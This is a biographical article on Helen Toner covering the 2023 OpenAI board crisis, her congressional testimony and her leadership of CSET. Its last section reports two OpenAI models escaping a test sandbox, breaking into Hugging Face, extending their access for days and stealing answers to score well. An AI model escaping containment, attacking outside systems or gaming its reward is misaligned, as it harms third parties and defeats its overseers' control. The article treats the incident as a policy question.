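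She later told the Wall Street Journal that she had been responding to an "intimidation tactic", and that she meant the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to exist. She was right on paper, since investors had signed agreements stating this. But she was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, when the board needed them to stay. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that she was not right in this case.

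That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. According to Sutskever, the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He recalled a call with Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, and said the other directors were much more supportive than he was. He remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

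Toner has publicly denied that account of her position. Sutskever was unsure of several details, and his recollection alone can't settle the matter. A merger by itself would not have betrayed OpenAI's principles, because its charter had promised to join forces with a "value-aligned organization" if that would prevent a dangerous race. But giving control to a company co-founded by Karnofsky's wife would have confirmed the worst suspicions about how Toner joined the board.

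On Monday 20 November, Microsoft said it had hired Altman. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing, but more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction.

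Toner gave several reasons for the revolt. Staff had heard that the company would collapse unless Altman returned immediately with a board of his choosing. Some expected to make a lot of money from a coming sale of employee shares, while others cared about their work and their teams. She also said that people who had suffered under Altman were afraid to speak in case he returned and punished them. This last claim is hard to check because employees would have signed the letter whether they feared Altman or were content with him.

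Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, but the accusations in the memo came from Sutskever and Murati, who had worked with Altman for years.

By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to him. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman. Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo stayed. However, Altman had to accept an outside investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Toner agreed to resign as part of the settlement, and LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, lists 29 November as the end of her term.

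### The dispute afterwards

Toner said little at first. In her December 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, she said the board had acted because it did not trust Altman, not because of safety. She refused to give examples while the investigation was under way.

In May 2024, two days before the podcast came out, she and McCauley published an essay in The Economist. They stood by the dismissal and wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety rules. They also reported that senior leaders had complained of a "toxic culture of lying". They concluded that companies building AI can't reliably govern themselves when so much money is at stake. They cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as further evidence, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board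 members* (2024).

In her deposition two years later, Toner gave the same account in more careful language. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She had gone further on the podcast, saying that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Sutskever's memo contained a similar claim, which had reached him through two other people. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied it and says Altman had to choose between the two jobs. The Y Combinator claim is the weakest part of Toner's public case, and the board's decision does not depend on it.

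Taylor and Summers answered the essay within days. The Decoder reports that the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale for a review that drew on dozens of interviews with directors, executives and advisers. By their account, the firm found that concerns about AI safety had not made it necessary to replace Altman. They said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of dealing with him (Benzinga, *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*). They regretted that Toner kept returning to questions the review had examined.

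Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, rightly called this a straw man, because the old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never claimed an immediate safety problem. The experience of Taylor and Summers is also weak evidence about earlier years, since a chief executive who has just lost and regained his job has strong reason to be open with his new directors.

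WilmerHale's other findings are less favorable to Toner's side. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it to. The firm also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed particular incidents. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had not learned what really happened.

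Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissal, came to a similar view, testifying that the process was "rushed" and that the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He also said he did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person, and he could not confirm whether McCauley had. His testimony calls for some caution because he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had little to gain by admitting that he had failed to check his own memo.

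Murati's testimony makes the directors' distrust of Altman look reasonable but their handling of it look poor. AI Law Wiki's *News Musk v Altman Trial Day 6 2026* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She said he had undermined her, and that the problems continued after he came back. Yet she had wanted him back in November 2023, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process people could trust.

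Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury.

The trial ended that month in a verdict for OpenAI. Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His lawyers used the events of November 2023 as evidence of how Altman treated the people who were supposed to oversee him, but the verdict did not decide whether Toner and her colleagues had good grounds to remove him, because the jury did not have to rule on that question.

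## Public advocacy and the leadership of CSET, 2024 to 2026

Altman's dismissal made Toner far better known than her research had. CSET's list of her work consists mostly of papers and essays up to 2022, but most entries since 2025 are interviews, hearings and comments to the press. When she returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Wiblin suggested that people in Washington had judged the old board more kindly than the technology industry had. She replied that reactions still varied widely. Whatever officials thought of the firing, she was one of the few AI policy researchers who had helped oversee a leading AI company.

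### The TED talk

In her 2024 TED talk in Vancouver, *How to Govern AI*, Toner said that people outside the field often tell her they don't understand AI, and that experts tell her nobody else does either. One reason, she said, is that researchers can't agree on what intelligence is, so they can't agree on what they are building or how close they are to it. The Wright brothers, by contrast, knew what it meant to fly before they knew how to build a plane. Researchers used to separate narrow AI, which does one task, from general AI, which could do everything a person can, but ChatGPT fits neither category.

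The other reason is that a modern AI system consists of millions, billions or even trillions of numbers, which a computer adds and multiplies. Researchers can look at all of these numbers but can't yet tell what most of them do.

Toner thought governments should act anyway, because people were already using AI everywhere. Researchers had found parts of one system that they could turn up or down to make its answers angrier or more honest, and she hoped they would understand much more in five or ten years. She told her audience not to let the technology or its makers intimidate them, and she thought people without deep technical knowledge were also entitled to an opinion on how society should use AI.

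Most of the measures she proposed to Congress later that year would help the government learn more before it decides anything else. This partly avoids the risk that it will write bad rules for a technology it doesn't understand.

### Telling the Senate what insiders believe

On 17 September 2024, Toner testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to Senator Richard Blumenthal's announcement, he and Senator Josh Hawley wanted to explore how to protect consumers from AI's harms and to hear from people who had worked in the industry.

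In 2019 Toner had treated human-level AI as something to read about at weekends, but by 2024 it was the main subject of her evidence to the Senate. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told senators that people in Washington took talk of AGI for science fiction or marketing, while scientists at the leading companies were entirely serious about building it. She said many of these scientists thought they could do so within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also thought they might be unable to control the result. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard control would be.

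Her case for acting depended more on the heavy pressure companies were under to release products quickly and the lack of a reliable way to measure how dangerous a system was. At some companies, she wrote, staff did only as much safety work as they could fit in before the launch date, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She had learned on OpenAI's board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

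She recommended that developers of high-stakes systems disclose their training data, test results, safety practices, accidents and internal use of new models. A federal authority would license independent auditors, who could see confidential material and check a company's claims without publishing its secrets. Employees would get legal protection for reporting dangers even when their employer had broken no law. She also asked for research on measuring AI, more technical experts in government and clearer rules on who is liable when AI does harm.

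Toner and Zachary Arnold had written about several of these measures in the online journal Lawfare. The measures would help with harms that AI was already causing, so senators could vote for them without believing in AGI. For the longer term, Toner pointed to "if-then commitments", in which a developer or a government decides in advance how to respond if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added specific protections.

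AI companies often objected that the science of safety was too young for any regulation. Toner answered that this had not stopped them from building and selling more capable systems. Her answer is a stronger argument for disclosure than for audits. A company can report its test results even if the tests are poor, but an auditor needs a standard to judge the company against, and by Toner's own account nobody had a good one.

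### Secrets and disclosure

The House Judiciary subcommittee that called her on 7 May 2025 had the opposite worry. It was asking how to keep American companies' trade secrets from China, and its chairman, Darrell Issa, warned that compulsory disclosure could hand those secrets to foreign adversaries (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025, transcript).

Toner replied that security and transparency mostly concern different information. A company needs to protect its models, training methods, datasets and chip designs. The public benefits more from knowing what a model can do, what goals its developers train it to pursue and how they manage the risks. A company can reveal that its model is good at hacking without revealing how it built the model. If information is both important and sensitive, the company can give it to the government through a secure channel or show it to an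 auditor who works in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, thought that government files would attract spies. His example was an October 2023 order, since revoked, that would have made some companies tell the government how they protected their models. Hackers who stole that information would have known exactly how to break in. This objection is strong against collecting security plans but much weaker against publishing safety test results. Villasenor agreed that disclosure rules could generally avoid trade secrets, though he said it would depend on the industry.

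Toner did soften her position on training data. When Representative Jamie Raskin included it in a list of things she wanted companies to disclose, she said she would "not necessarily" ask for that, although she had asked for it eight months earlier. The change fits her view that datasets are trade secrets, but it would hurt authors who want to know whether a company trained a model on their books.

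Her top priority was to expand the voluntary work the government and the companies already did together. Intelligence agencies were warning companies about hackers, and an institute in the Commerce Department was testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people attack power grids or make biological weapons. She also suggested relaxing competition law so that companies could cooperate on security, and making it easier for them to vet their staff. When Representative Thomas Massie asked whether the cooperation with government should be compulsory, she said, "No, most likely not."

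She also defended the limits on chip exports, which another witness, Benjamin Jensen, called futile. Toner said DeepSeek had trained its famous model on chips it bought between the first American limits, in October 2022, and the stricter ones of 2023. On that account, the model showed a gap in the first rules, which the government had since closed.

### Taking over CSET

Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025. She succeeded Dewey Murdick, who had led the centre for nearly five years, according to its newsletter. She told Fast Company, in an interview quoted by CSET, that she would lead a team of 50 analysts, data specialists, and operations and external relations staff. CSET had been about that size in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she recalled that when the founders proposed a whole organisation for technology and national security,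 people asked whether they meant four people.

In an Axios interview that month, *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), she said Congress could begin learning about advanced AI without a new law, by inviting executives to hearings and asking how they tested their models and what they had found. She thought that the companies' growing teams in Washington were useful because they understood the technology, but that what they said about it often differed from what their engineers said. She also wanted more attention to the relationships people form with AI companions, a subject policy experts had long been embarrassed to discuss. She hoped they would consider the benefits as well as the worst cases.

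CSET still called Toner its interim director in April 2026. By 28 July, when Fortune published an article by her, she was executive director. The exact date of the change is unclear because CSET had sometimes left "interim" out of her title since the previous autumn.

In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Toner set out four priorities for the centre after a strategy review: the American and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI in national security, the governance of frontier AI and the progress of science. In its work on China, for example, CSET's researchers examined nearly 3,000 contracts for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military had awarded, and found that newer companies were selling to it alongside the traditional state-owned ones. Analysts can learn more from such records than from speeches about China's intentions, although secret purchases may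 not appear in them.

Project ATLAS is meant to do something similar for science. CSET already had a Map of Science, which groups research papers by subject. ATLAS will use large language models to extract details from papers and find fields that are starting to grow, so that officials can plan for a new technology before it reaches the market. The project is too new to know how well it will work.

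CSET's money now comes from a wider group of donors. In 2025 Google's charitable arm and an individual donor, Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett Foundation were among those who gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and Nvidia gave less. Richard Danzig, whose report on technological risk Toner had helped to fund in 2017, made a small gift. Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CSET's early money, is not among the listed donors. This partly answers critics who said the centre depended on one funder, but it creates another difficulty, because Toner wants closer oversight of frontier AI companies and one of CSET's largest donors belongs to one.

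### When AI builds AI

In the summer of 2025 CSET held a private workshop on AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. Toner and her colleagues published the findings in January 2026 as "When AI Builds AI". They wrote that leading companies were already using their own systems in research, with each generation helping to build the next. Experts disagreed sharply about how far this could go. Toner wrote in the annual report that there had nevertheless been some unexpected agreement at the workshop, and that it had helped identify the further data needed to judge what automation will lead to.

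A simple calculation helps explain the disagreement. Suppose programming takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The project then goes only twice as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. But if AI can also choose the experiments and interpret the results, human work no longer limits the project's speed, although a shortage of chips still might. AI systems could then help build better ones, with each taking less time to build than the last. Researchers call a runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

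Outsiders can't tell which of these is happening unless they know what companies do with their own models. In April 2026, Toner therefore asked Congress to seek data on companies' internal use of AI and their progress in automating research. Such data might not settle what will happen later, but it would make it harder for a company to keep a sudden acceleration secret.

### Distillation

The occasion for that request was a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 22 April 2026 about Chinese theft of American technology and how to stop it. Much of Toner's evidence concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and then trains a weaker "student" to answer as the teacher did. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, as Google does with its Gemini Flash models.

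American AI companies object when rivals use their models to build competing ones, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to do this. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but little evidence of how much it helped them. Distillation can speed up parts of a project, but it doesn't give a company the original model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason China was keeping up, and told the senators that Chinese engineers were "genuinely innovative". American AI companies also faced other forms of theft. A hacker got into OpenAI's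 internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage.

She therefore advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation. To catch distillation, a company has to flag suspicious customers, and it will sometimes flag academics and ordinary businesses by mistake. In IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026), she said the best immediate step would be for the government to clarify competition law. American companies already exchanged some warnings about attacks, but their lawyers told them to limit this in case regulators took it for collusion. She also wanted companies to improve their own security and Congress to pass committee chairman Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

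Others thought she underrated the danger. The day after the hearing, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation by foreign companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for further action in *AI Distillation Attacks*, including policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. In June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), which had published Danzig's report, argued that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new American model they distill, and that this was happening just as AI might begin to speed up its own development.

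That last point is serious, because even a modest boost could matter a lot if AI research is about to accelerate. But it doesn't show that distillation helps China more than hiring, hacking or buying chips does. Much of the public evidence also comes from the American companies, which have a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

Hawley asked what good it would do to beat China if American companies then put millions of Americans out of work. Toner said it was important to stay ahead, but that with so little government control over how companies develop AI, "the winner of any AI race between the U.S. and China is AI". She doubted some of the companies' timelines, but thought that within ten years they might well build machines that could replace most workers.

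### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a "sandbox", a closed computer environment where its researchers were testing them on difficult cybersecurity problems. The models had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spent several days extending their access to its systems. In an article for Fortune on 28 July, Toner called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out itself. She wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it and still did not know how to prevent it.

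She explained that the models had stolen the answers to get a high score. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system meets its goal in a way its developers did not intend.

Toner's main concern was that the rules did not cover companies' internal use of unreleased models. The Trump administration had begun to press companies to test their most advanced models before release. But a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and this attack showed that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. Toner compared AI developers to laboratories that handle deadly germs, where the government inspects the work as well as the products.

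She proposed that companies regularly run the existing release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every three months. She suggested that the government might later place its own examiners inside AI companies, as it does at large banks, and require the companies to report accidents. She had asked for disclosure of accidents and internal use as early as September 2024, but now she had an example that was easy to understand.

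Her argument has some weak points. One of the two models was already on sale to the public, so release tests had not prevented the attack even where they applied. The escape happened during a test, and testing dangerous models more often would create more chances to escape unless companies built better sandboxes. Toner wrote that no current policy would have required anyone to report the attack. California has required large developers to report some critical safety incidents since January 2026, so she is right only if the attack fell outside that law.

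Bruce Schneier, a security expert, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argued that governments should concentrate on defence because attempts to control AI are futile. Other companies' models could do the same thing, and he thought worldwide rules were close to impossible. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank that works on Europe and the United States, warned against hasty laws because a commercial model's safety restrictions had got in the way when Hugging Face asked it to help fight off the attack. The company had to use an open Chinese model instead.

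CEPA's example is a good argument for giving defenders quick access to strong models. It is a weaker argument against Toner's proposal, because a quarterly test of internal models need not delay a release. Schneier is probably right that no government can keep such abilities from spreading for long, but defenders can prepare better if they learn early what the next models can do. At present, the companies that build those models are usually the first to find out.
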